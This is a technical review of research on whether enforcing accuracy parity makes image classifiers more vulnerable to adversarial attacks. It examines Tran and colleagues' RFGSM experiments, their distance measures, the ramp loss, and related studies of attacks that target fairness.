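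A milder penalty moves the threshold only part of the way to the fair position. According to another theorem in the paper, the threshold moves steadily left as λ rises from 0 to (K − 1)/(K + 1), or 0.67 here, and then stays at the fair position. The formula for the threshold is the natural classifier's, with ln K replaced by ln(K(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)). At a λ of 0.5, it gives a threshold of 0.03, a natural error of 28.7% and a boundary error of 1.6%. Boundary error rises about half as much as it does under full fairness, and natural error rises a quarter as much. Partial fairness therefore reduces accuracy less, but added vulnerability makes up a larger share of the total increase in error.

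This theorem's formula does not match the penalty printed in the paper. That penalty sums over both groups and reaches the fair threshold at a λ of 0.33, half the stated value. The formula would be right if the penalty averaged over the groups instead. The order of the thresholds is the same either way, because a λ of 1 is above both values.

The paper illustrates the thresholds for means of −1 and 1, once with K at 5 and once with K at 10, but its main theorem does not cover the second case. For these means, the theorem allows a K of at most 7.4 even when ε is zero, and of at most 5.05 when ε is 0.1. With a K of 10, the positive class is so spread out that negative inputs are still more common at its mean, and the natural threshold would be about 1.15, above both means. A direct calculation at an ε of 0.1 still gives a larger boundary error for the fair threshold (2.2%) than for the natural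 one (0.4%), which supports the paper's general point.

### Average distance is a poor measure of vulnerability

Tran and colleagues explain the result by the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. They define an input's distance as the largest perturbation size that cannot change its prediction. With a single threshold, this is the gap between the input and the threshold. Under the conditions of the main theorem, they prove that the average distance is largest for the robust classifier and smallest for the fair one. In the example, the averages are 2.95 for the robust classifier, 2.91 for the natural one and 2.53 for the fair one.

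They also prove that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance to the inputs of all thresholds between the means. If two equally common classes have the same error rate, as many inputs are wrongly labelled positive as wrongly labelled negative, so half of all inputs lie on each side of the threshold. The fair threshold is therefore the median of the inputs, which is the point with the smallest average distance to them. This argument doesn't require the inputs to be normally distributed.

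For a small ε, the number of predictions an attacker can flip depends on how many correctly classified inputs lie within ε of the threshold, not on the average distance. The average also includes misclassified inputs, which a large distance does not protect. Among correctly classified inputs alone, the average distance in the example is larger for the fair classifier (2.80) than for the unfair one (2.64). The fair classifier is still more vulnerable, because its threshold cuts through the densest part of the negative class.

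The threshold with the smallest average distance can also have the smallest boundary error. For example, if the two classes have means of −2 and 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the fair threshold is 0, with an average distance of 2.02 and a boundary error of 0.6% at an ε of 0.1. Moving the threshold to 1 raises the average distance to 2.08, but the boundary error more than doubles, to 1.3%, because the new threshold is closer to the centre of the positive class. Treating a fall in average distance as evidence of vulnerability therefore also requires measuring how many inputs lie very close to the boundary.

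### Equal spreads and unequal classes

The conflict disappears if the two classes have the same spread. The natural, fair and robust thresholds are then all halfway between the means, so fairness reduces neither accuracy nor robustness. A moderate difference in spread has a small effect. With means of −1 and 1, an ε of 0.1 and a K of 1.5 instead of 5, making the classifier fair raises its natural error from 20.5% to 21.2% and its boundary error from 2.3% to 2.5%. The example with a K of 5 is close to the most extreme case the theorem covers for these means and this ε.

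The theorem also holds only if the classes are equally common. The fair threshold depends only on the error rate within each class, so it does not move when the class proportions change, but the natural threshold moves towards the rarer class. With a K of 5, if a sixth of inputs are negative, the natural threshold between the means is −0.67. The natural and fair classifiers are then identical, so the penalty has no effect.

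### A classifier with two thresholds

Limiting the classifier to a single threshold makes fairness seem to require a larger loss of accuracy than it does. Tran and colleagues call the natural threshold the Bayes classifier, which normally means the most accurate classifier possible for the data, but it is only the most accurate single threshold. The positive class has five times the spread of the negative class and is more common on both sides of it, so the best classifier predicts "negative" between −2.96 and 0.79 and "positive" everywhere else.

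This classifier has a natural error of 16.5%, compared with 26.0% for the single threshold. The best fair classifier of the same kind predicts "negative" between about −2.40 and 0.23 and has an error of 19.0% on both classes. Requiring fairness now reduces accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 10.9.

The added vulnerability shrinks less when the classifiers have two thresholds. At an ε of 0.1, the boundary error is 1.4% for the natural classifier and 2.5% for the fair one, a gap of about 1.1 points instead of 1.5. The fair classifier still has to move its thresholds into the narrow class to help the wide one. This gives the theory some support, because fairness still increases vulnerability in a more capable classifier, although the effects are not the same size as in the original example.

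### Groups that are not the labels

The assumption that the groups are the labels matters most for real uses of fairness. A lender, for example, wants equal error rates for men and women, not for people who repay and people who default. If both groups contain both labels, equalising their error rates can move the threshold in either direction, and the theorem does not imply that it must move towards a crowded region.

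An invented example with 200 inputs shows that fairness can even reduce vulnerability:

| Value of x | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 negative | 50 negative, 6 positive |
| 0.45 | 6 negative | 4 positive |
| 0.55 | 10 positive | none |
| 1 | 40 positive | 40 positive |

A threshold of 0.5, like any other between 0.45 and 0.55, gives the highest accuracy. It makes no errors on group A and 10 on group B, a natural error of 5%. At an ε of 0.1, an attacker can flip the classifications of the 16 group A inputs at 0.45 and 0.55, which adds a boundary error of 8%.

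A threshold of 0.25 makes 6 errors on each group, so it satisfies accuracy parity exactly, with a natural error of 6%. No input lies within 0.1 of the threshold, so the boundary error is zero. Making this classifier fair lowers its accuracy by one percentage point and reduces its robust error from 13% to 6%. The average distance to the boundary also falls slightly, from 0.455 to 0.45, which would have wrongly suggested that the fair classifier is less robust.

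The example is contrived, and it does not show that fairness usually has this effect. It does show that the conflict comes from accuracy parity combined with a particular arrangement of inputs, rather than from accuracy parity alone. In this arrangement, accuracy on the group with more errors can improve only if the boundary moves into the dense part of the other group.

### More features and trained networks

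The theorems cover a single input feature, while an image has thousands of input values. Tran and colleagues write that an appendix extends the model to higher dimensions, and they refer readers to the preprint for it. But the revised version of *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, from 23 November 2022, contains proofs only for a single feature.

The same mechanism can operate in many dimensions, where a much smaller ε is enough. Suppose an input has d features that vary independently, each with the same gap between the class means and the same two standard deviations, in the ratio 1 to K. The best linear classifier then applies a threshold to the sum of the features, which again follows a normal distribution in each class. After the sum is divided by √d, its standard deviations are the original ones, while the gap and the attacker's budget are both √d times as large. An input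 with 100 features, a gap of 0.2 in each and an ε of 0.01 therefore reproduces the worked example exactly.

Real images do not fit this description, because neighbouring pixels vary together and different features distinguish different classes. A fairness penalty can then change which features the classifier relies on, as well as its threshold. For a linear classifier, the l-infinity distance from an input to the decision boundary is the absolute difference between the input's score and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Changing the weights can therefore change the distance of every input, even if no prediction changes.

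The theory also compares exact optima for the error rate, while training a network only approximately minimizes a loss such as cross-entropy. A confidently wrong prediction counts as one error but can add a very large loss, so a few such predictions in one group may move the boundary much further than equal error rates would require. A network may also be able to reduce the weaker group's errors by learning better features for it, without any deliberate increase in the other group's errors. In that case, the one-threshold model gives no reason to expect inputs to move closer to the boundary.

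## What the experiments with RFGSM found

Tran and colleagues tested their theory by training image classifiers with and without a fairness penalty and attacking both kinds with RFGSM. They published the results as a preprint in November 2022 and at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in August 2024. The fair classifiers made more mistakes on clean images. The attack also flipped more of their correct predictions, so their boundary error was up to 9% higher than that of the classifiers trained without the penalty. A weak attack could produce a difference this small by accident, so the strength of the evidence depends on how they ran RFGSM and which models they attacked.

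### Faces, clothes and photographs

The study uses three datasets. UTKFace contains over 20,000 photographs of faces, which the study uses at 48 by 48 pixels. Tran and colleagues built two tasks from it: predicting ethnicity (White, Black, Indian, Asian and Others) and predicting age, divided into nine bins. They say that predicting such traits from a face is flawed and ethically troubling, and that they use the data only to demonstrate the effect. The other datasets are CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes at 28 by 28 pixels.

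CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST contain no protected groups, so the study treats the image classes as groups. A fair CIFAR-10 classifier must therefore be about as accurate on cats as on trucks. The theory also assumes that the classes are the groups, but this is rarely true in data about people.

It is unclear whether the UTKFace experiments tested the more usual case, in which the labels and the protected groups are different attributes, for example by predicting age while equalising accuracy across ethnicities. The paper gives "protected groups and labels" as ethnicity or age, "resulting in two distinct tasks". This could mean that each task uses the same attribute for both, or that one attribute supplies the labels and the other the groups. If each task uses the same attribute for both, every experiment in the study is of the kind for which the theory predicts a conflict.

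Tran and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and two standard image networks, VGG-13 (published in 2014) and ResNet-50 (2016). They did not train VGG-13 on Fashion-MNIST because the images are too small for it. They varied the penalty weight λ from 0 to 2, and used the same range for the exponent q in the method that concentrates on the groups with the highest losses. They ran each setting ten times. The main attack was l-infinity RFGSM at several budgets, and the preprint adds PGD with an l2 budget.

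The training settings are less certain. According to the conference paper, the UTKFace networks trained for 70 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.001, and the others for 200 epochs at 0.1. In the preprint, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, the main text gives different settings from a table in the appendix. The settings matter for the attack as well as for reproducing the networks, because long training usually makes a network more confident, and confidence can weaken a gradient attack.

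### How large the effect is

On every task, the gaps between the groups' error rates shrink and the natural error grows as λ rises. The boundary error under RFGSM is also higher at a λ of 1 or 2 than at zero. Tran and colleagues show this in detail for VGG-13 on the UTKFace ethnicity task, and report the same trends for the other networks and datasets and for the method controlled by q. According to a heading in the conference paper, boundary errors increase "as fairness decreases", but the text below it describes the opposite.

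Apart from the plots, the only measure of the effect's size is the 9% figure. The conference paper calls the boundary errors of fair models "up to 9% larger", which could mean percentage points, but *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* calls it a relative increase. If that wording is accurate, when a natural classifier has a boundary error of 40%, the fair classifier's would be at most 43.6%, rather than 49%. That is a modest difference for errors the paper describes as "much higher", and since 9% is the maximum, the typical increase must be smaller.

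The boundary error understates the added vulnerability, though, because the fair classifiers start with fewer correct predictions. As an invented example, suppose the natural classifier has a natural error of 20% and a boundary error of 40%, and the fair classifier has 25% and 43.6%. The attack then flips 50% of the natural classifier's correct predictions and 58% of the fair classifier's. In relative terms, this success rate is 16% higher for the fair classifier, while the boundary error is 9% higher. The real success rates must also have risen by a larger proportion than the boundary errors, since the natural errors rose too.

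A pair of photographs in the conference paper shows why it is important to separate the two kinds of error. Both were attacked in an age task:

| Person | Classifier | Prediction before the attack | Prediction after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, aged 0–10 | Natural | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Child, aged 0–10 | Fair | 0–10 | 50–60 |
| Woman, aged 50–60 | Natural | 30–40 | 30–40 |
| Woman, aged 50–60 | Fair | 50–60 | 10–15 |

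The paper presents both examples as cases in which the fair classifier is more brittle, which is right for the child. But the natural classifier gets the woman wrong both before and after the attack, while the fair one gets her right until it is attacked. Both classifiers therefore have a robust error on her photograph.

### How hard the penalty pushes

A λ of 1 is a much stronger penalty in these experiments than it may seem. With two equal groups, training starts to gain from a higher loss on the better-off group once λ is above 0.5. With more groups, this happens sooner. Take five groups of equal size, three with a loss below the average and two above it. The total that training minimises then gives each of the three easier groups a weight of

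0.2 − 0.8λ

and each of the two harder groups a weight of 0.2 + 1.2λ. The weight on the easier groups is negative for any λ above 0.25. At a λ of 1, it is −0.6, so raising the loss of one of these groups by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.06. For the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, with five on each side of the average, the weight on an easier class is 0.1 − λ, or −0.9 at a λ of 1.

This incentive to do worse on the easy groups would explain the clear rise in natural error. It also means the experiments compare ordinary training with a particularly blunt way of enforcing fairness. A method that improved accuracy on the weaker groups without changing it on the others might satisfy accuracy parity equally well but affect robustness differently.

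The published comparison does not include a classifier trained without the fairness penalty but made as inaccurate or as low in confidence as the fair one, for instance by stopping its training early. This control would be useful because if RFGSM flipped as many of its predictions as the fair classifier's, fairness itself would not be the cause.

### Which RFGSM did they run?

Neither version of the study gives alpha or the number of gradient steps. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* names Torchattacks as the source of the attacks, but the library's default for RFGSM has changed from one gradient step to ten, so knowing the library is not enough to tell which version of the attack was used.

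The missing alpha matters even more because the study varies epsilon. In the formula in Kim's paper on the library, the gradient step has a length of epsilon minus alpha. Someone who changes epsilon and leaves alpha at its default gets a different kind of attack at each budget:

| Epsilon | Gradient step if alpha is 2/255 | Gradient step if alpha is 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | −6/255 |
| 4/255 | 2/255 | −4/255 |
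| 8/255 | 6/255 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 14/255 | 8/255 |

With a step of zero the attack only adds random noise, and with a negative step it lowers the loss and helps the classifier. The low end of the curve would then show each model's robustness to noise. Tran and colleagues may have adjusted alpha for each epsilon, for example to half of epsilon, which would avoid the problem, but a reader cannot tell whether they did.

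RFGSM can be roughly checked without knowing alpha. When epsilon is large enough for a strong attack to fool both classifiers on every image, the fair classifier must have the lower boundary error, because it classifies fewer images correctly without an attack. The two boundary error curves should therefore cross as epsilon grows. If the fair classifier's boundary error is still higher at such an epsilon, RFGSM is failing to find adversarial perturbations that exist.

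### Confidence in place of distance

In the theory, vulnerability depends on the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. That distance is hard to compute for a network, so Tran and colleagues instead use the difference between the two largest softmax outputs, the network's probabilities for its two most likely classes. They report that this gap falls sharply as λ rises, on both UTKFace and CIFAR-10, and treat this as confirmation that fairness moves inputs closer to the boundary.

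The gap measures the network's confidence, which can change while the boundary stays where it is. If a network with two classes scores the true class 2 higher than the other, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the gap is 0.76. Dividing all of the network's scores by two reduces the lead to 1 and the gap to 0.46, but doesn't change any prediction or any input's distance to the boundary.

The fairness penalty is likely to reduce confidence directly, since it favors a higher loss on the easier groups. Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 on every input in such a group, so the true class has a probability of about 0.90. Raising the loss to 0.4 lowers that probability to 0.67 and the softmax gap from 0.81 to 0.34. The network still classifies every input correctly, possibly with the same decision boundary. Since the penalty may narrow the gap without moving the boundary, a smaller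 gap is weak evidence that the inputs are closer to the boundary.

Some evidence supports using a network's scores to estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary, but it comes from other kinds of model. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared the l-infinity distance of each test image with the gap between its two highest scores before softmax. Most of the networks it used were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In most of the networks, images with a smaller gap tended to be closer to the boundary, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. The link was much weaker in two networks.

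That correlation concerns the order of images within one network, whereas the fairness study compares averages between networks. Halving every score would change the average lead but not the order of the images or the rank correlation. Ngnawé and colleagues also caution that distances may mean little for fragile networks, on which every image is vulnerable. The networks in the fairness study's main comparison had no adversarial training and are probably fragile.

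A better estimate of distance to the decision boundary was available in 2022 from FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB on all 10,000 test images for each network. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. Running FAB on the fair and natural classifiers would show how many images lie within any given epsilon of the boundary, which the average softmax gap cannot show.

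### Could the natural classifiers only look robust?

RFGSM may also work less well on the natural classifiers if they are more confident, because more of their gradients may round to zero. Fairness would then appear to increase vulnerability, even if it only made the network less confident and its gradients more useful to the attacker. The study offers the sharp fall in the softmax gap as an explanation of its result, but that fall is also a reason to doubt the measurement.

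Suppose a fair and a natural classifier have the same true boundary error, and RFGSM finds every vulnerable image on the fair one. If it misses about one in twelve on the natural one, the fair classifier's boundary error will look 9% higher. One-step attacks can miss a much larger share on ordinary networks, as Kim's small comparison of FGSM and PGD showed.

Still, confidence may not be the cause, because rounding only becomes a problem once the true class leads by about 20. Some networks trained for 200 epochs at a high learning rate may reach that lead on many images, but the 9% comes from UTKFace, where training was shorter. One-step attacks can also fail because the loss is curved, and we can't know in advance whether the curvature affects the natural or the fair classifiers more.

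The l2 PGD tests in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* answer some of these doubts because they show the same trend. PGD recomputes its gradient after every step, so the result probably does not depend on the failure of a single gradient. But if PGD also uses cross-entropy, as it usually does, it too can fail when the gradient vanishes, as it did on the confident network that Croce and Hein tested. Averaging over ten training runs does not solve this problem either, because it reduces random variation between runs but not a fault that affects the attack in every run.

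Dividing the scores by 10 or 100 before the attack would test the suspicion in a few minutes per network, and so would attacking with the difference of logits ratio. The conference paper reports neither check. Its results therefore show that RFGSM flips more of the fair classifiers' correct predictions, but they don't prove which classifiers are easier to fool in general.

### Training for fairness and robustness together

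Tran and colleagues also trained networks on the UTKFace ethnicity task to be both fair and robust. These networks minimise

L + L_adv + λ · (|L_A − L| + |L_B − L| + …)

where L_adv is the average loss on images that PGD has perturbed during training, with an l-infinity budget of ε*. A larger ε* gives a stronger defence. The fairness penalty compares only the losses on clean images, so it does nothing to equalise how well the groups withstand an attack.

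The conference paper adds the clean loss L to the objective in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. It does not mention new experiments, and it drops a plot of the average distance to the boundary. The extra term affects how to read λ, because when ε* is zero, L_adv equals L and the total is 2L plus the penalty. A λ of 2 then has the same effect as a λ of 1 in the main experiments.

A larger ε* lowered the robust error at every value of λ that Tran and colleagues tested, but it raised the natural error considerably. A larger λ reduced the differences between groups. The researchers conclude that fairness, robustness and accuracy are hard to achieve together, and the loss of accuracy supports this. But adversarial training still made fair classifiers more robust, which may matter more to a developer who wants both fairness and robustness than the vulnerability of an undefended classifier.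 To show that fairness weakens a defended network, one would have to compare networks with the same ε* and different λ, preferably by the share of correct predictions that the attack flips. The text gives no figures for this comparison.

More recent work does report success rates for such models, in a different setting. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined PGD training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, which is a form of demographic parity. They then attacked six numerical features, such as age and working hours, with PGD at an epsilon of 0.3 standard deviations:

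| Model | Training | Accuracy on clean records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Accuracy alone | 76.5% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 74.0% | 2.4% |
| Logistic regression | PGD with parity limit | 69.1% | 1.9% |
| Small network | Accuracy alone | 78.3% | 18.6% |
| Small network | PGD | 77.5% | 3.3% |
| Small network | PGD with parity limit | 74.3% | 3.0% |

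Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. The parity limit lowered it by 3 to 5 points and did not make the remaining correct predictions easier to flip. The slightly lower success rates are not good evidence of an improvement, because there were only three runs per model. Rivas and Frank did not include a model trained for fairness without PGD in this comparison, so their results do not test the main claim of the RFGSM study, which concerns undefended classifiers.

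### The ramp loss

To reduce the conflict, Tran and colleagues propose replacing cross-entropy with the ramp loss, which cannot exceed 1:

ramp loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − Y · f(X)))

Here Y is the true label, either −1 or 1, and f(X) is the model's score, which is positive when the model predicts 1. The loss is zero when the score is on the right side of zero by at least 1. It rises linearly to 1 as the score approaches zero, and stays at 1 for every wrong prediction. For a score on the wrong side by 5, the ramp loss is 1, whereas cross-entropy is about 5 and the exponential loss, another common choice, is about 148. The ramp loss therefore limits how far a few badly misclassified inputs can move the boundary.

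On the UTKFace ethnicity task, fair VGG-13 classifiers trained with the ramp loss had lower natural and boundary errors than those trained with cross-entropy. The conference paper gives the formula only for two classes, but this task has five, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess how to extend it.

A calculation with the one-threshold Gaussian model supports the idea and shows where most of the benefit comes from. The table uses the earlier example, with means of −1 and 1, K = 5 and ε = 0.1. The score of an input is its distance above the threshold, and a strong penalty makes the average losses of the two classes equal:

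| What the two classes share | Threshold | Error on the negative class | Error on the positive class | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.67 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 2.3% |
| Ramp loss | −0.33 | 25.1% | 39.5% | 32.3% | 2.0% |
| Cross-entropy | −1.52 | 69.9% | 30.7% | 50.3% | 2.0% |

Equalising cross-entropy overshoots, leaving the classifier worse than chance and making the negative class the disadvantaged one. The ramp loss avoids this, with a robust error of 34.3% compared with 52.3% for cross-entropy. Tran and colleagues also found lower robust errors for the ramp loss than for unbounded losses in the Gaussian setting. But the two losses have the same boundary error to one decimal place in this experiment, so nearly all of the improvement is in accuracy on clean inputs. Both boundary errors are still well above the natural classifier's 0.8%. A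 bounded loss corrects the overshoot but does not remove the part of the conflict that comes from accuracy parity itself.

The example also suggests that some of the harm measured in the main experiments comes from penalising differences in cross-entropy instead of error rates. A real network can equalise its losses in many more ways than by moving one threshold, so its overshoot is probably much smaller.

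The measured effect of the ramp loss on the boundary error of real networks again depends on which loss the attack used, which the study does not state. If RFGSM followed the gradient of the ramp loss, that gradient would be exactly zero for every image with a score of 1 or more on the correct side. The attack would only add its random step to such images, and the network would look robust even if it were not. Attack libraries normally use cross-entropy, however the model was trained. With cross-entropy, the bias is probably against the network, because scores beyond 1 do not lower the ramp loss any further. The trained network is therefore likely to be less confident, which gives the attack better gradients. A lower boundary error would then be more believable.

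### What has followed

No one appears to have published an independent replication, or another comparison of fair and natural classifiers that uses RFGSM. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* says the code will be released once the paper is accepted, but no public copy is known. Without the code, the uncertain details (alpha, the number of gradients, the training settings and the roles of ethnicity and age) are hard to settle. A replication would take little compute by current standards because the images are small and the networks are old.

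Other researchers cite the result as established. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) uses it as evidence that fairness interventions can weaken robustness, and attributes this to the fall in average distance to the decision boundary. The RFGSM study's measurements of that distance are its weakest, because for the networks it used only softmax gaps.

Research has since moved towards attacks on fairness itself, which perturb inputs to widen the gap between groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) reports that small gaps on clean data can become large under such attacks, and that enforcing fairness in training does not necessarily prevent this. It proposes adding adversarial training. In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue that making a model's fairness harder to attack also helps protect its accuracy, and vice versa.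 These findings are consistent with the RFGSM results, because a classifier can be fair on clean images without being trained to stay fair under attack.

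## Whether other attacks and other notions of fairness give the same answer

Research on fairness and robustness makes four claims that are easy to confuse:

- Enforcing fairness makes a classifier's correct predictions easier to flip by changing its inputs.
- Training a classifier to withstand attacks widens the gaps between groups or classes.
- An attacker can change inputs to make a classifier less fair, instead of less accurate.
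- Corrupted training data does more harm to a fair classifier than to a natural one.

Tran and colleagues used RFGSM to test whether fairness makes predictions easier to flip. The other claims involve different attacks or compare different models, so evidence for them does not settle that question.

### Fair training and attacks on accuracy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison between fair and natural classifiers with a stronger attack. The closest is Rivas and Frank's experiment on census records, in which a parity limit did not raise the attack's success rate against PGD-trained classifiers.

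Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. Under attack, the limit lowered the logistic regression model's accuracy by 4.6 points and the small network's by 3.1, slightly less than on clean records. If the limit had also made predictions much easier to flip, accuracy should have fallen more under attack than on clean records.

This is evidence against a general conflict, but not against the result of Tran and colleagues. PGD training may have removed a weakness that enforcing fairness would otherwise have caused. The two studies also enforced different notions of fairness, one demographic parity and the other accuracy parity.

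A classifier that becomes fairer by one measure can become less fair by another. In the same experiment, the parity limit halved the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. It also changed which group had the higher true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier recognises. In the small network, this rate went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. The results varied by about five points between the three runs, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, a finding about the robustness of "fair" classifiers may hold for only one notion of fairness.

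Individual fairness instead requires similar people to receive similar predictions. In *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested it on text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. They also compared pairs of texts that differ only in words such as "actor" and "actress". Robustness and individual fairness can support each other, because if a model's error is at most some amount on both texts of a pair, its two predictions can differ by at most twice that amount.

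Li and colleagues also ranked four language models by robustness and by fairness under these attacks. The two rankings have a correlation of zero, but the robustness scores range only from 0.700 to 0.717 and the fairness scores from 0.972 to 0.977. With four models and such small differences, the rankings provide little evidence about whether the two properties conflict. They also compare different models rather than the same model with and without fair training.

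### Adversarial training and the gaps between classes

The evidence that adversarial training affects classes unequally is much better. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training, then attacked both versions with PGD at 8/255 and measured the error in each class. The groups are the ten image classes, which are equally common in the data.

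The table gives their errors for the two hardest and the two easiest classes. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it:

| Class | Natural error, ordinary training | Natural error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training | Attack success rate, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 73% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
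| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 30% |

PGD training increased the gap in natural error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The network also remained much easier to attack on cats, even among the images it classified correctly.

The gap in robust error between classes was zero after ordinary training only because PGD made the network misclassify every image. Adversarial training lowered robust error on both cats and cars, and the gap appeared because the error fell by 65.7 points on cars but only 17.3 on cats. On clean images, however, adversarial training reduced accuracy on cats, and by far more than on cars.

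Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a model of two normally distributed classes, which Tran and colleagues later used in a one-feature version. Making the classification threshold robust adds errors on the more widely spread class, which was already harder to classify, and removes some errors on the other class.

Fairness moves the threshold in the opposite direction, so in this model the two claims describe the same conflict. Real networks can change far more than one threshold, so the CIFAR-10 measurements don't show that a fairness penalty would make the network easier to attack.

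Other researchers have found the same disparity between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that adversarial training widens existing differences between classes, even when the training data is balanced. According to *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, training with a larger perturbation budget also widens the gap in robust accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* lists proposed causes, including differences in how hard the classes are and biases the network learned during earlier training. *GF-Score* (2026), a method for certifying the robustness of each class, cites training methods from as late as 2025 that aim to reduce the disparity.

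The newest results for protected groups are mixed. In the experiment by Rivas and Frank, PGD training hardly changed the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions on clean records. The gap fell from 19.0 to 18.5 points for logistic regression and from 18.6 to 18.3 for the small network. Under attack, PGD training made the classifiers fairer by this measure. Without it, the attack widened the gap by 4.9 points for logistic regression and 5.6 for the network, but with it, by only 0.7 and 0.6.

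The results were less favourable for the gap in true positive rates, which rose on clean records from 12.2 to 17.3 points in the logistic regression model after PGD training. The results again varied by nearly five points between runs, so this increase could be due to chance. But Rivas and Frank cite an experiment by Sooksatra and Rivas (2021) in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalised odds on the same dataset.

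One group can also be easier to attack than another in a model that has had no adversarial training. *No Metric Is an Island* (Buselli, 2025) calls the greater vulnerability of disadvantaged groups "robustness bias". This is a difference between groups within one model, so a researcher has to compare models trained with and without a method to show that the method caused it.

### Attacks on fairness itself

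An attacker may want a classifier to favour one group, whether or not it makes more errors overall. Chai and colleagues studied such attacks in their 2025 paper, and a 2023 preprint of the work, *To be Robust and to be Fair*, describes the method in detail. (Its title differs by one word from that of the paper by Xu and colleagues.) The attack is PGD with a different loss:

fairness loss = |average score of group A − average score of group B|

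The score is the predicted probability of the favourable outcome. The attack raises the score of everyone in the group that is already better off, and lowers the score of everyone in the other group. An attack on accuracy instead lowers the score of anyone who should receive the favourable outcome and raises the score of anyone who should not. For loan applicants, the two attacks compare as follows:

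| Applicant | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group, would repay | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Advantaged group, would default | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Disadvantaged group, would repay | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Disadvantaged group, would default | Raises the score | Lowers the score |

The attacks agree for half of these types of applicant. For the others, an attack on fairness can correct a mistake, for instance by making the classifier approve a creditworthy applicant from the advantaged group whom it had wrongly rejected.

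A completely successful fairness attack would approve the whole advantaged group and reject everyone else. If half of each group would repay, accuracy would be 50%. If the accuracy attack succeeded completely, every prediction would be wrong. Accuracy would be zero, but equalised odds would hold perfectly because both groups would have the same error rates. A small fairness gap under attack is therefore reassuring only if the classifier is also accurate.

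A classifier that is fair on clean data can quickly become unfair under an attack that targets fairness. In the preprint's example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict gender and the protected attribute was age. At an epsilon of 0.1, the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people rose from 0.03 to 0.86. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this epsilon allows each value to change by about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual 8.

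The experiments used CelebA and three tabular datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended. All the classifiers were small fully connected networks. The attack sharply increased the differences between groups in models without adversarial training, and three ways of enforcing fairness on clean data did not prevent this. Adversarial training against attacks on accuracy helped, and combining it with fair training helped more.

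In *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) designed another attack on fairness, for classifiers that recognise attributes of faces. They measured whether the classifiers stayed fair across demographic groups under attack. They report that the attack works on several kinds of network and that a training method designed to resist it reduces the damage. Together with the results of Chai and colleagues, this makes a strong case that fairness on clean inputs is not enough if someone has a reason to attack it.

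### Whether the 2025 result contradicts the RFGSM study

Chai and colleagues conclude that robust fairness and robust accuracy support each other. Their conclusion is about fairness that lasts under attack, whereas the main experiments in the RFGSM study trained classifiers to be fair only on clean images. It therefore addresses a different question from the claim by Tran and colleagues, although the two sound like opposites.

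The experiments also compare different models. To test whether robust fairness protects accuracy, the preprint compares two networks under an accuracy attack on the Adult dataset, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against the fairness attack. The second network did much better. Tran and colleagues instead compared ordinary training with and without a fairness penalty.

Both results could be true of the same data. Fair training could make a classifier more vulnerable to an attack, while adversarial training against attacks on fairness makes it less vulnerable. For example, the attack might flip 30% of a natural classifier's correct predictions, 36% after fair training and 12% after the adversarial training.

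The preprint found that fair training on clean data did not by itself protect fairness under attack. If it had, there would be a contradiction, since robust fairness should also protect accuracy. The study already had fair networks without adversarial training, so it could have tested the claim of Tran and colleagues directly by running its accuracy attack on them, but it ran that attack only on the two networks described above.

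The theorems in the preprint do not settle this question either. One of them gives an upper limit on how far an accuracy attack can move the score of a correctly approved person in the advantaged group. The limit is the change that a fairness attack causes for a similar person in the other group, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two people and with the number of input features. In an invented case with 100 features, ten steps of 0.01, a distance of 1 and a smoothness constant of 1, the added term alone is 1. A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than that, so the limit would rule nothing out. Even when the limit is useful, lowering it does not guarantee a smaller actual change.

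### Corrupted training data

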